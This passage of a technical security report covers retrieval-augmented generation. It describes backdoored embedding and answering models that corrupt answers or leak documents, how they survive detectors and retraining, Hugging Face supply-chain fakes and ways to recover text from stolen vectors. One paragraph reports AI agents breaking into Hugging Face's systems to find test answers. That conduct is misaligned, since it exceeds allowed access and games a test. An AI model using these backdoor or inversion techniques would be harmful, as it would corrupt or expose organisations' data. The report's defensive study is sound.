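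Some attacks need no planted text. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, altered two embedding models and left the document store, a copy of Wikipedia, unchanged. They studied agentic search, in which a language model writes its own search queries and decides when it has read enough. The trigger could be a word as common as "author". When it appeared in a question, one version of the backdoor replaced useful passages with irrelevant ones, and the system's F1 score, which measures how closely answers match the correct ones, fell by 19 to 31 points. Without the trigger, the score stayed within two points of the original model's.

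Another version returned the same existing article, about Pavia Cathedral, whatever the triggered question was about. The article ranked in the top three in every round of searching for at least 99.8% of these questions, even though the language model kept changing its queries. A third version raised the language model's average number of searches by 78% to 88%, which increased the cost of each answer.

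These backdoors can make a system useless or expensive, but they give the attacker less control over the answer because the system can only retrieve what the store already contains. An attacker who wants the system to state a specific false figure for parental leave still needs a document with that figure in the store, although an outdated edition of the handbook might be enough.

### Comparing the model with another one

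If someone publishes a model as an exact copy of a well-known one, the simplest test is to compare the two files. Any difference in the weights is a reason to reject the copy. This test doesn't work for a model advertised as adapted for Korean or legal documents, because its weights are supposed to differ.

A defender can also compare the two models' outputs. DisarmRAG's objective keeps the vectors of questions in place and moves the vector of the planted instruction, so embedding the entire store with both models and listing the chunks whose vectors moved most might expose that instruction. This test would miss attacks that move the vectors of questions. To find those, the defender would have to run users' actual questions through both models and look for unusual changes in the results. Legitimate fine-tuning also moves vectors, so both tests would produce false alarms.

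The second model doesn't have to be related to the first. Two independently trained models are unlikely to share a backdoor, so a chunk that only one of them ranks highly deserves a closer look. DisarmRAG's tests of combined vector and keyword search are weak evidence against this check, because that system averaged the two scores, with 70% of the weight on the altered model. If both scores run from 0 to 1, a passage with a perfect vector score gets 0.7 even if it shares no words with the question. A passage with a perfect keyword score would need a vector score above 0.57 to beat that.

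Requiring both models to rank a passage highly would be stricter and would probably remove DisarmRAG's planted instruction, which has no natural connection to the question. It wouldn't remove the false passages, because they begin with the question itself and an unaltered model retrieves them too. The attack would then resemble PoisonedRAG, which the language model's own checks often defeat. This requirement would need a second set of vectors and would exclude some good passages that unaltered models rank differently.

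An organisation can also run the questions for which a false answer would do the most harm and read the passages retrieved. The tester doesn't have to guess the attacker's exact wording. When Dai and colleagues reworded the target questions, the planted instruction still reached the top five results at least 99% of the time. But the test can only find text already in the store, so the organisation has to repeat it as new documents arrive.

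### Inspecting the weights

Earlier research had found that a backdoor can leave a trace in a language model's singular values, which describe how strongly each weight matrix stretches its input in different directions. Dai and colleagues looked for this trace in their own altered model. They assumed a defender with several advantages, including clean copies for comparison and knowledge of which layers had changed. Even so, the defender could not use the singular values to tell the altered model from the original. In both models, for example, the squares of the 32 largest singular values made up about 20% of the sum of all the squares.

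A defender who has the original model could subtract its weights from the altered model's to isolate the edit, which is low-rank and confined to a few layers. This would prove that someone had changed the model, but not that the change was hostile, because people also use low-rank methods such as LoRA for legitimate fine-tuning.

### Searching for triggers

Trigger search tries to reconstruct the attacker's trigger by looking for an artificial word that, when added to many different questions, moves their vectors sharply in the suspect model but not in a clean one. Dai and colleagues argue that this is nearly impossible against DisarmRAG, which reacts to particular questions and has no shared trigger word. Their claim is plausible, but they didn't test it.

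Xu and colleagues tested trigger search and five other kinds of detector on their own backdoors, which have a trigger word. Each detector scored 1,000 questions, 30 of which contained the trigger. The table shows how far each detector was from guessing when separating the two groups, on a scale from 0 (no better than guessing) to 50 (perfect separation). The last column shows results after the attacker had trained the model further to hide the backdoor.

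| Detector | What it examines | Backdoored model | After concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | The main direction in which question vectors vary | 46.5 | 29.3 |
| TopK Instability | Changes in results when harmless words are added | 44.6 | 14.7 |
| Activation Clustering | Unusual groups of question vectors | 41.2 | 23.8 |
| PICCOLO | Trigger search | 40.0 | 21.6 |
| Neural Cleanse | Trigger search | 38.2 | 19.4 |
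| STRIP | Variety of results when questions are mixed | 20.6 | 16.1 |
| RAP | Movement of vectors when harmless words are added | 11.4 | 10.9 |

Several detectors did well until the attacker took steps to evade them. Even the weaker scores in the last column are better than guessing, but they overstate what a defender could do in practice. The measure treats unusually high and unusually low scores for triggered questions as equally good detection, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which end of the list to investigate. The tests also don't show whether a detector can identify an altered model, because it will rate some questions as more suspicious than others even in a clean one.

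Such false alarms can occur even with models from reputable sources. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) proposes a way to assess a text encoder without knowing its training data or trigger. It found that OpenAI's official CLIP, a model for matching images with text, showed backdoor-like behaviour that nobody had planted.

Results from other kinds of model are mixed. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) reports better detection than earlier methods, but only for images. It gradually masks an image and tracks its vector, which hardly changes while the trigger remains active. For models that retrieve computer code, *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) found that Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and a detector of suspicious words all failed to identify the poisoned training examples. Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't search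 its training examples anyway.

### Trying to remove a backdoor

An organisation that can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might try to remove one by training the model further on clean data. This had almost no effect in the tests by Xu and colleagues. On HotpotQA, their backdoored model scored 25.6 on questions with the trigger before clean training and 25.5 after five rounds. It scored about 55 on questions without the trigger. Deleting the smallest 30% of weights in most layers before retraining made no real difference.

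They also tried a method in which the defender plants a second backdoor and then trains it away, hoping to remove the attacker's as well. The defender's backdoor went from working every time to never working, but the attacker's survived. A defender who tested only their own backdoor would have wrongly concluded that the model was clean.

The attack by Liu and colleagues was similarly durable. After they fine-tuned the altered model on harmless data, 81% to 94% of the increase in planted passages remained. Organisations often fine-tune embedding models on their own documents, and these results suggest that this would leave a backdoor largely intact.

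### A backdoor in the answering model

Checking the embedding model can't protect a system whose language model has a backdoor. In October, *RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described an attack in which the attacker controls neither the embedding model nor the documents. The attacker trains and publishes a language model, waits for an organisation to use it in a RAG system, and then sends that system questions containing a trigger. Retrieval works normally, but the language model replies with the retrieved documents in a disguised form that the attacker can convert back into readable text.

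The disguise defeats tools that look for similarities between answers and stored documents. Chen and colleagues tested three defences, and none lowered the attack's success rate by more than 10 percentage points. The same defences lowered by as much as 100 percentage points the success rate of an older backdoor that copied documents word for word.

RAGLeak succeeded in 58% to 100% of cases across three small language models and three collections of medical conversations, company emails and computer code. An extraction counted as successful if the model's answer overlapped enough with the retrieved documents. The results for code need a correction because clean models also met this criterion 40% to 44% of the time, as their answers resembled the retrieved code. On the medical conversations and emails, clean models met it at most 1% of the time.

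DisarmRAG mainly corrupts answers, while RAGLeak exposes confidential documents. RAGLeak's attacker must be able to question the system and sees only the passages each question retrieves, which numbered three in these tests. A public chatbot is therefore much more exposed than an internal one, and restricting which documents each user's questions can retrieve would also limit the leak.

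## Choosing and verifying an embedding model, 2025 to 2026

No known test reliably finds a backdoor in a finished model, so an organisation has to rely partly on who made it. The usual advice to choose a vetted, widely used embedding model is sound when the files come from the publisher itself, but much weaker when the repository is chosen for its familiar name and high download count.

### What a popular model offers

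A well-known publisher has a reputation to lose and usually has an official website where users can check which repository is genuine. Its models are also more likely to load without custom code. Maintainers have more reason to quickly fix flaws in the software around a popular model.

Researchers are also more likely to have tested a well-known model. For instance, a buyer can use Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison of nine embedding models to avoid the ones that are easiest to poison. The buyer is unlikely to find such figures for an obscure model.

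The greatest benefit may be that thousands of people hold the same file. An attacker who gives one organisation an altered copy risks exposure if anyone compares it with another copy. If the attacker alters the file at its source, anyone who kept an earlier download can show that it has changed.

The argument that many users would notice a fault is less convincing. Users notice a model that crashes or regularly retrieves the wrong pages, but they would probably miss a backdoor that affects one question about parental leave, because most of them never ask it and the rest get a fluent answer.

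### Misleading download counts

People can mistake a high download count for evidence that someone has vetted a model. The fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer concluded that someone had almost certainly inflated these numbers to make the repository look legitimate.

*Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a campaign that began in September 2026. Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, posing as small test versions of the language model Qwen2. The most popular had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and contained no model. Users who let this repository run its own code got a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker.

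Hugging Face's automatic scanners missed the threat because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, but ordinary Python code did the harm. Hugging Face removed the accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

Pluto Security estimates that the attacker earned about $5,000, which suggests a modest number of victims. Nine machines that apparently belonged to one cluster began mining together and stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened. Mining is easy to notice because it uses a lot of computing power, but a backdoor in an embedding model would not show up this way.

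These fakes posed as language models, but embedding models are popular too. Dai and colleagues report that text encoders, which include embedding models, account for over 45% of all model downloads on Hugging Face.

### Attacks that favour popular models

Attackers can optimise hostile passages offline against any popular model with public weights. One web page containing such a passage can then work against every organisation that uses the model and ingests the page. A fault in the original model would also affect all its users.

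Inversion tools also appear first for common models. Someone who steals vectors made with GTR-base or OpenAI's ada-002 can immediately start inverting them with the networks that Morris and colleagues released. For other models, the thief may first need a few days to train new networks.

Choosing a rare embedding model or keeping the choice secret is a weak defence. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, and a model's name makes a poor key because there are so few plausible answers. An attacker who narrows the choice to twenty models can write a passage for each and plant all twenty. At the $0.21 per question that Chang and colleagues paid for their search, this would cost about $4 per targeted question, although prices differ between models.

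The attacker may not need twenty guesses, since passages built for one model often work on others. An attacker who has stolen vectors can also narrow down which model produced them by counting the numbers in each vector. GTR-base produces 768 numbers per text, bge-m3 produces 1,024 and text-embedding-3-small normally produces 1,536.

Secrecy is therefore a poor reason to choose an obscure model. It would hinder attackers only slightly, and the organisation would lose independent tests and a reference copy. Privately fine-tuning a well-known model is a better way to make the weights hard to guess, although malicious passages built for the public version might still work.

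### Originals and derivatives

Many people who use a popular model don't download the original. The embedding model bge-m3, published by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), has over 355 fine-tuned versions and 67 quantised ones, according to Dai and colleagues. Fine-tuned versions have been trained further, often for a particular language or subject. Quantised versions store the weights with fewer bits to save memory. The multilingual-e5-large series has at least 161 third-party variants.

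Some of these variants are also popular. A Korean version of bge-m3 has more than 85,000 downloads, and a quantised version from the account Xenova has more than 12,000. Dai and colleagues mention these two to show how readily developers adopt such models, but present no evidence that either is malicious.

BAAI's reputation and test results don't carry over to a variant made by someone else. An organisation that downloads a quantised copy of the Korean version may be trusting three separate parties: BAAI, the person who did the Korean training and the person who did the quantising. Any of them could have added a backdoor. In the scenario Dai and colleagues consider, the attacker also uploads new versions from time to time to change which questions the backdoor affects.

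Merging models by combining their weights, as developers sometimes do, doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Dai and colleagues cite earlier work, BadMerging, in which backdoors survived merging with success rates above 90%.

An organisation that needs a quantised model can often make one from the original with free software, which removes a third party from the supply chain. If it uses someone else's, it can compare that model's vectors with the original's. Rounding the weights should move all the vectors only slightly, so a text whose vector moves much further than the rest deserves investigation. This comparison is less informative for a fine-tuned model, where the safer choice is also to start from the original and do the training in-house.

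### Reused account names

Even the correct address can lead to the wrong model. Hugging Face identifies each model by its author's account name and the model's name, and many programs download whatever is at that address. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that anyone could register an account name after its owner had deleted it.

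An attacker finds a deleted account whose models people still use, registers its name and uploads a malicious model under the old model's name. Programs that refer to the old address then download the attacker's version.

If the original model disappears before an attacker takes over its name, downloads fail and users might notice. They get no such warning if the owner moved the model to a new account before deleting the old one, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one. Downloads keep working until the attacker takes over the old name, which ends the redirection.

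Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. On both, they registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model with hidden code and gained access to the environment that ran it. They also found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began checking daily for models whose authors had disappeared and blocking their deployment.

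### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. The company had been testing their hacking ability, and the models were looking for the test answers.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models and said its published packages and container images were clean. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that the agents had obtained write permissions, though Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that had reached users.

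The break-in is therefore not evidence that anyone received an altered embedding model. But it is a good reason to record a model's fingerprint somewhere other than the hub. An organisation that had already done so could check for itself whether a new download matched the old one.

### Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

That fingerprint is a hash, a short value calculated from a file's contents. With SHA-256, a standard method, changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

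Hugging Face also gives every saved version of a repository an identifier called a commit hash, and developers can pin a model to one version by putting its hash in their code. A label such as "main" doesn't fix the version, because the publisher can move it to newer files. The publisher of two of the malicious models that Düzgün found added a harmful command later, and pinning would have protected users from it. Pinning also protects against attackers who reuse an account name, because their new repository doesn't contain the pinned version and the download fails.

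Software that requests a pinned version still relies on the hub to send the right files. An organisation can remove that dependence by calculating each file's SHA-256 hash locally and comparing it with a stored value. Neither method helps if the first download was a fake, because the pinned version and the stored hash would both come from the fake.

A publisher's signature can help users verify a model the first time they download it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. The software hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes with a private key or a verified online identity. The user recalculates the hashes and checks the signature. Someone who takes over the publisher's Hugging Face account can replace the files but can't produce a valid signature without also controlling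 the key or identity.

A valid signature proves where a model came from but not that it is safe, since an attacker can sign a backdoored model under their own name. The user therefore has to find out whose signature to expect, preferably from the publisher's website rather than the model's page on the hub.

A bill of materials is a list of a system's components. For an embedding model, it can include the version, the file hashes, the model it was derived from and the software libraries. It records only what its author declared, so a dishonest uploader can name the wrong original model. It is most useful after someone discovers a problem, when the organisation needs to find every system that uses the affected model or library.

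The table compares how the checks that can block a model would handle four situations.

| Situation | Pinned hash | Publisher's signature | Retrieval tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the files after approval | Detects it | Detects it unless the replacement has a valid signature | May detect it |
| An attacker reuses a deleted account name | Detects it | Detects it if the user checks who signed | May detect it |
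| The user first downloads a fake | Misses it | Detects it if the user checks who signed | May detect it |
| The real publisher releases a backdoored model | Misses it | Misses it | May detect it |

### Retrieval tests on the organisation's own documents

A retrieval test is the only one of these checks that examines what the model does. For the employee handbook, the tester could write 200 questions, note which chunk answers each one and count how often that chunk appears in the top five results. This shows whether the model suits the documents, which a public benchmark can't establish. It would also expose a badly quantised copy or a fake that returns useless vectors.

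A 200-question test can't measure small changes, though. If the right chunk reaches the top five for 90% of the questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be four points higher or lower. Dai and colleagues' backdoor, DisarmRAG, typically lowered retrieval scores by about one point, which is two questions in this test.

A random sample is also unlikely to include the question an attacker has targeted. If employees might ask 10,000 different questions and the attacker has chosen one, a sample of 200 has a 2% chance of including it, so it can't replace the separate check of high-risk questions.

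### Self-hosted models and hosted services

Customers of a hosted embedding service don't load a model file, so the file can't run malicious code on their machines. But they usually have no weights to hash or signature to verify, so they must trust the provider about which model is running. The provider may itself have taken the model from a hub, as the tests on Vertex AI and Azure AI Foundry showed.

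If an embedding provider claims to run an open model, the customer can partly check this by embedding a few hundred texts with a local copy of that model and comparing the vectors with the provider's. Rounding normally causes small differences, but large ones suggest a different model or different settings.

A self-hosted model stays the same until someone replaces its files, but a provider could change a hosted model without changing its name or telling customers. The embeddings of new questions would then no longer be comparable with those of the stored chunks, and the rankings could become meaningless without any error message. Customers can check for this by embedding a fixed set of texts every day and comparing the results with saved vectors. Providers also retire models. OpenAI shut down its first generation of embedding models in January 2024, and customers who still used them had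 to embed their documents again.

The clearest advantage of self-hosting is in data retention. Hugging Face used an open language model on its own machines to analyse a break-in, and reported that none of the attacker's data or the credentials it referenced left the company's environment. An organisation can likewise keep its documents in its own environment by running the embedding model itself.

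A hosted service's rights to keep and use data depend on the contract and sometimes on the type of account. According to its 2025 documentation, OpenAI did not train on data sent through its API by default, but could keep the data for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Approved customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini API allowed it to use content from the free service, but not the paid one, to improve its products. These terms change, so a buyer needs to check the version in force on the day of signing.

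Courts can also override a provider's normal deletion period. For several months in 2025, a court order in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* required OpenAI to keep data it would otherwise have deleted. The order affected API customers unless they had a zero-retention agreement.

For confidential documents, an original open model from a known publisher, running on an isolated server, is usually the stronger choice if the organisation has staff to maintain the server. A small organisation that would leave the server unpatched may be safer with a hosted service that keeps no data.

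### A short acceptance procedure

1. Find the repository through the publisher's own website and check the account name letter by letter. Ignore download counts and trending lists.
2. Choose the original model. If only a variant will do, make it in-house or investigate its publisher as a separate supplier.
3. Download a specific version to an isolated machine. Confirm that the weights are in safetensors format and that the model loads without running its own code.
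4. Verify the publisher's signature if there is one. Record the SHA-256 hash of every file and store the hashes away from the hub.
5. Run the retrieval tests, including the questions where a false answer would do the most harm. Compare the results with those of an unrelated model.
6. Enter the model, its hashes, its origin and its software libraries in the bill of materials.
7. Copy the approved files to an internal store and configure the embedding servers to load models only from there.
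8. Repeat the procedure before accepting any new version.

For a hosted service, the contract replaces steps 3, 4 and 7. It should name the exact model, require notice before any change and state how long the provider keeps the text. The customer should still run the retrieval tests and save a set of reference vectors on the first day.

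## Recovering text without the embedding model, 2025 to 2026

Vec2text, the best-known method of recovering text from vectors, requires access to the model that made the stolen vector, because it embeds each of its guesses with that model. Vec2vec, a 2025 method, requires neither this access nor leaked vectors paired with their texts. Stolen vectors may therefore be at risk even if a company trained the model that made them privately or the model's provider has shut it down.

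*ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) replaced queries to the embedding model with a small number of leaked texts and their vectors. ZSinvert (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) and the method in *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) still query the model but need no training. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec.

| Method | What the attacker needs besides the target vectors | What it recovers |
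|---|---|---|
| ALGEN | Tens to hundreds of texts with their vectors from the same model | Some of the wording and a minority of names |
| ZSinvert | Queries to the model | The gist |
| Zero2Text | Queries to the model | Some of the wording |
| vec2vec | Tens of thousands of other vectors from the same model, without their texts | Topics and scattered details |

### A few leaked texts and their vectors

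Two embedding models can represent the same texts equally well with different numbers. Suppose a second model produces (−z, x, y) wherever the model in the handbook example produces (x, y, z). The vector for the question about parental leave changes from (1, 2, 2) to (−2, 1, 2), and the vector for the matching chunk changes from (2, 3, 6) to (−6, 2, 3). Their similarity is still 0.952, so search works as before, but an inverter built for the first model would recover the wrong text from both vectors.

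An attacker who has a few texts along with their vectors can work out the conversion. In ALGEN, the attacker first trains a generator that turns vectors from the attacker's own embedding model into text. This took three hours on one graphics card with 150,000 public sentences, and the same generator works against any victim. The attacker then embeds the leaked texts with that model and looks for a matrix W that converts the victim's vectors, E_V, into the attacker's, E_A. The least-squares solution takes a single step:

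W = (E_VᵀE_V)⁻¹ E_VᵀE_A

Multiplying any other stolen vector by W gives a vector that the generator can read.

Chen and colleagues used ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 100. With 1,000 leaked pairs, ALGEN scored between 38 and 46 on six embedding models, including two from OpenAI. The generator scored only 54 on vectors from the attacker's own model, so the conversion lost fairly little. Vec2text, which normally trains on millions of pairs, scored below 20 with the same 1,000. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) had already avoided queries by training a stand-in for the victim's model, but it used about 8,000 leaked pairs.

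Thirty pairs were enough for ALGEN to score above 20. The paper describes a one-pair attack as partially successful, but its score of about 10 is barely above the 7 for random vectors. Names were harder to recover than general wording. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines missed and invented names, ALGEN scored 20 to 24 for all named entities and 11 to 15 for dates. Its ROUGE-L scores also fell to between 15 and 22 on web passages that differed from the generator's training text.

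Chen and colleagues then tried to protect the vectors. Secretly reordering the numbers in each vector helped only slightly, because an attacker can fit the matrix to the new order. Random noise strong enough to cut ROUGE-L from 38 to 21 for OpenAI's ada-002 also cut the accuracy of a three-way classifier from 74.5% to 49.5%.

They conclude that no defence they tried was effective, but their results for differential privacy, which adds noise according to a formal privacy limit, look better than that conclusion suggests. ROUGE-L fell to between 11 and 13, about the same as for random vectors in that test, and at the weakest privacy setting the classifiers kept almost all their accuracy. Search requires finer distinctions than classification, so a RAG system might not work as well with such vectors. Kim and colleagues report that differential privacy did not adequately stop their attack.

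### Queries without training

An attacker who can query the embedding model doesn't need leaked pairs of text and vectors, because every query produces one. Vec2text uses these pairs to train two networks for each embedding model. ZSinvert skips this training, so an attacker can use it on a new embedding model as soon as the model is available. A language model writes a rough candidate, then repeatedly paraphrases and corrects it, and ZSinvert keeps the versions whose vectors are closest to the stolen one.

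Zero2Text reconstructs text one token at a time. A small language model proposes next tokens, and a free embedding model on the attacker's computer embeds each resulting text. A matrix, fitted much as in ALGEN, then estimates the vectors the victim's model would return. The attacker sends only the most promising candidates to the victim's model and uses the real vectors to improve the matrix before choosing the next token. As the estimates become more accurate, the method gives them more weight relative to the language model's ranking of the tokens.

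Kim and colleagues tested this on 200 web passages and 200 texts from medical papers. Against text-embedding-3-small, Zero2Text had a ROUGE-L of about 26 on both collections, compared with about 14 for ALGEN and 8 for vec2text. The comparison favours Zero2Text, because the other two methods had only 1,000 training texts, all from an unrelated collection. Zero2Text's similar scores on web and medical text are more informative. It learns afresh for each vector, so it doesn't depend on having trained on the right subject.

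Neither ZSinvert nor Zero2Text works if the attacker can't query the model.

### How vec2vec works

Vec2vec is designed for an attacker who has stolen a large set of vectors but can't query the model that made them and may not know which model it was. The attacker knows that the documents are text in a particular language and has access to a different embedding model. Vec2vec is meant to translate the stolen vectors into that second model's space, where tools such as ZSinvert work.

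This is possible because embedding models tend to agree on which texts are similar. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) gives the example of "I love your dog" and "I love my cat". Their similarity depends on what they mean, so two good models should give them roughly the same similarity score.

In the handbook example, the sick pay chunk has a similarity of 0.735 to both the parental leave chunk and the parking chunk, but those two have a similarity of only 0.306 to each other. The second model, with its rearranged numbers, gives the same three similarities. Someone who saw only its three unlabelled vectors could identify sick pay as the one close to both of the others. They couldn't tell parental leave from parking, because swapping those two labels leaves the similarities unchanged. A fourth text would usually distinguish them, and such ties matter much less among thousands of texts.

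Vec2vec's task is harder because the thief's texts differ from the stolen ones, so there are no exact matches. It has to align two sets of embeddings by their overall shape. Jha and colleagues base their method on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 conjecture that different neural networks converge on the same underlying representation as they grow. They make the stronger claim that a program can learn to translate between text models' embeddings without seeing any matching pairs.

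Small networks called adapters convert each model's vectors into a shared space and back out. Both models share one further network between the adapters. F₁ translates vectors from the unknown model's space to the known model's, and F₂ translates them back. Training has four goals.

- Other networks, called discriminators, try to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and should fail. A similar contest takes place within the shared space.
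- A vector that enters the shared space and returns directly to its own model's space should be almost unchanged.
- A vector x that makes the full round trip should also return to where it started, so F₂(F₁(x)) ≈ x.
- Translation should preserve the similarity between any two vectors x and y, so F₁(x)·F₁(y) ≈ x·y.

A translator could fool the discriminators even if it swapped parental leave with parking, because the resulting cloud would still look realistic. It could also pass the round-trip test by swapping them back. Preserving pairwise similarities rules out most such swaps. Jha and colleagues started with a translator that matched 91% of passages correctly, and the figure fell to zero when they removed any one of the similarity goal, the round trip or the discriminator in the shared space.

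### How well the translation works

Jha and colleagues translated vectors between five text embedding models in all 20 directions. They trained each translator on vectors of one million passages from each of its two models, with no passage in both sets. All the passages were 64 tokens long and came from Natural Questions, a collection based on Wikipedia. They then translated the vectors of new passages and checked whether each result was closer to the target model's own vector for that passage than to its vectors for 8,191 others.

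In 16 of the 20 directions, at least 95% of the passages did, and the lowest figure was 82%. The average cosine similarity between a translated vector and the correct one ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, although values as high as 0.96 also appear in the paper.

Six of the 20 directions were between GTE, E5 and Stella, three models based on the same older network, BERT. Their vectors matched at least 99% of the time without translation, so only the other 14 directions test how well vec2vec translates. It got 82% to 100% correct in those.

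The results were much weaker on 8,192 hospital records. Across all 20 directions, the share of correct matches ranged from 1% to 100%, but both perfect scores were for translations between GTE and Stella. Among the 14 directions between unrelated models, the best result was 60%, and half were 12% or lower. These results are still far above the roughly 0.01% expected by chance. Results for translation to and from CLIP, which matches images with text, also ranged widely, from 0% to 72% on ordinary Wikipedia passages.

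The hospital test also gave the attacker an advantage, because its translators had learned from a million vectors of Wikipedia text made by the supposedly inaccessible model. Someone who stole a hospital's database would have only the vectors of medical records to train on. Jha and colleagues did not test this, so the result could be better or worse.

### What the translated vectors revealed

Jha and colleagues tested what a thief could learn about patients by comparing each translated record with 2,673 disease descriptions and taking the ten closest. When the translation was between unrelated models, these ten included at least one of the patient's actual conditions for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 3% to 20% for the untranslated stolen vectors and 76% to 100% for the correct vectors.

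They also applied ZSinvert to the translated vectors of 50 Enron emails. For the best pairs of models, GPT-4o judged that 80% of the reconstructions revealed something about the original email. The details revealed included names of people and companies, dates, financial information and lunch orders.

The recovered wording was poor, however. An email that began "The following expense report is ready for approval" came back as "The upcoming expense statement from YYYY MM Dec". A reader would learn that the email was about expenses, but not whose they were or how much. The 80% therefore measures how often something leaked, and isn't comparable with the share of texts that vec2text recovers exactly. Errors in translating the embedding add to errors in inverting it.

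### How many vectors the thief needs

The attacker can make unlimited vectors with their own model, so the main constraint is the number of stolen vectors. Jha and colleagues varied this number for one pair of models, treating GTE as the unknown model and GTR as the attacker's.

| Vectors from the unknown model | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 81% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 500,000 | 92% |
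| 1,000,000 | 92% |

At the handbook's rate of three hundred chunks per eighty pages, 50,000 vectors would correspond to about 13,000 pages. A large company could easily store that much, but the handbook alone would be far too small.

Dar's method, mini-vec2vec, needs fewer vectors and much less computing power. It assumes that, roughly speaking, a rotation is enough to convert one embedding space into the other. It sorts each set of vectors into 20 clusters, then matches clusters between the sets by comparing how similar each one is to the others in its own set. It repeats this 30 times to reduce the effect of bad matches. It then uses the matched clusters as reference points to pair individual vectors with similar ones in the other space, calculates the rotation from these pairs, and refines it.

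With about 26,000 vectors from each model, mini-vec2vec correctly matched 96% to 100% of passages in the same 20 directions. Each run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec needs one to seven days on a graphics card. Dar tested only passages from Natural Questions and did not try to recover any text, so the improvement in translation may not improve the quality of the reconstructed text.

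In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) reran both methods on Natural Questions with ten pairs of models. They measured the share of candidates that lay closer to a translated vector than the correct match did, which would be 50% for random guessing. Vec2vec averaged 41% and mini-vec2vec 0.03%. Vec2vec trains with discriminators, which is unstable, and Jha and colleagues had selected the best of several attempts. In a similar test on brain scans, Schnaus and colleagues averaged their runs instead, explaining that nobody can identify the best attempt without known matches. Mini-vec2vec is therefore more dependable for an attacker, and it also needs less computing power.

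A thief also can't tell beforehand whether the attack will work. Schnaus and colleagues found that translation succeeds when two models arrange the same items in similar ways, but the usual measures of that similarity require matching items, which the thief doesn't have. Translation is probably also harder when each side uses a different collection. When Schnaus and colleagues matched images with captions, their method's error rose from 15% to 24% when the captions came from a different collection.

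### Identifying the model

A thief who can find out which public model made the vectors can query that model and does not need to translate them. *Embedding Inference Attack* shows that an attacker can identify the model through a search system's normal interface, without seeing any vectors. The attacker sends a query, notes which documents come back and runs the same query on a copy of the documents with each candidate model. The attacker then rules out any candidate that retrieves a different set, because the same model would have retrieved the same documents.

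In tests with 13 open models, a few ordinary questions in succession were usually enough to identify the model. A single string of random letters also worked, because the documents ranked closest to such a string differ widely between models. In AnythingLLM, a ready-made RAG application, the language model refused to answer these strings, but the application still displayed the retrieved chunks. Adding a reranker did not stop the attack. In the tests that retrieved three documents, it raised the number of ordinary questions that could identify the model on their own from 1,249 to 1,860, although a few of the random strings stopped working.

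The system can discard results below a minimum similarity. A threshold of 0.5 stopped every random string from identifying the model, but 580 of about 7,400 ordinary questions could still do so on their own. It also cut the share of relevant passages found by LaBSE, one of the embedding models, from 54% to 15%. Hiding the retrieved chunks would be more effective, but users could no longer check an answer against its sources.

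The attack requires a copy of the document collection, so it would work better against a public help site than an employer's private handbook. It also requires a list of candidate models that includes the right one, and the researchers did not test commercial models. Someone who has stolen the vectors and knows the exact text of one chunk may find it easier to embed that chunk with each candidate model and look for the same vector in the stolen set.

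### What this means for a stolen database

Vector databases often store each chunk's text beside its vector, so many thieves would not need these methods. Attacks on vectors matter when the text is stored elsewhere or is better protected, for example when a company encrypts the text but leaves the vectors readable for search.

If only the vectors leak and they came from a public or commercial model, keeping the model's name secret offers little protection, because the thief can try the popular candidates and then use vec2text or Zero2Text. Only a model that outsiders can't query is a real obstacle. Without leaked pairs, the thief would then have to rely on translation, which needs a large number of stolen vectors and has so far produced topics and fragments.

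Privately fine-tuning a public model may not create this obstacle. GTE, E5 and Stella came from different teams, yet their vectors were similar enough to match without translation. A company's fine-tuned version of a public model would probably stay at least as close to the original, so a thief could try tools built for the original on the company's vectors. None of these studies tested this, but the possibility is a good reason not to rely on a fine-tuned model's secrecy to protect the vectors.

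Leaked pairs may also be easier to get than the term suggests. Suppose an employer stores both text and vectors for the handbook, but only vectors for its personnel files. If both collections use the same embedding model, a thief who copies the database gets three hundred pairs from the handbook and can use them with ALGEN on the personnel files. Someone who can upload documents and read the resulting vectors can create pairs deliberately. Storing the two collections in separate databases with separate passwords would make the first attack harder. Using a different embedding model for each collection would make the handbook's pairs much less useful.

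## Replacing personal data before embedding, 2025 to 2026

No inversion method can recover a name from a vector if the name was never in the embedded text. Removing personal details before embedding therefore protects them against future inversion methods as well as current ones, and keeps them from the embedding provider. But detectors miss some names, and the remaining text can identify a person without naming them.

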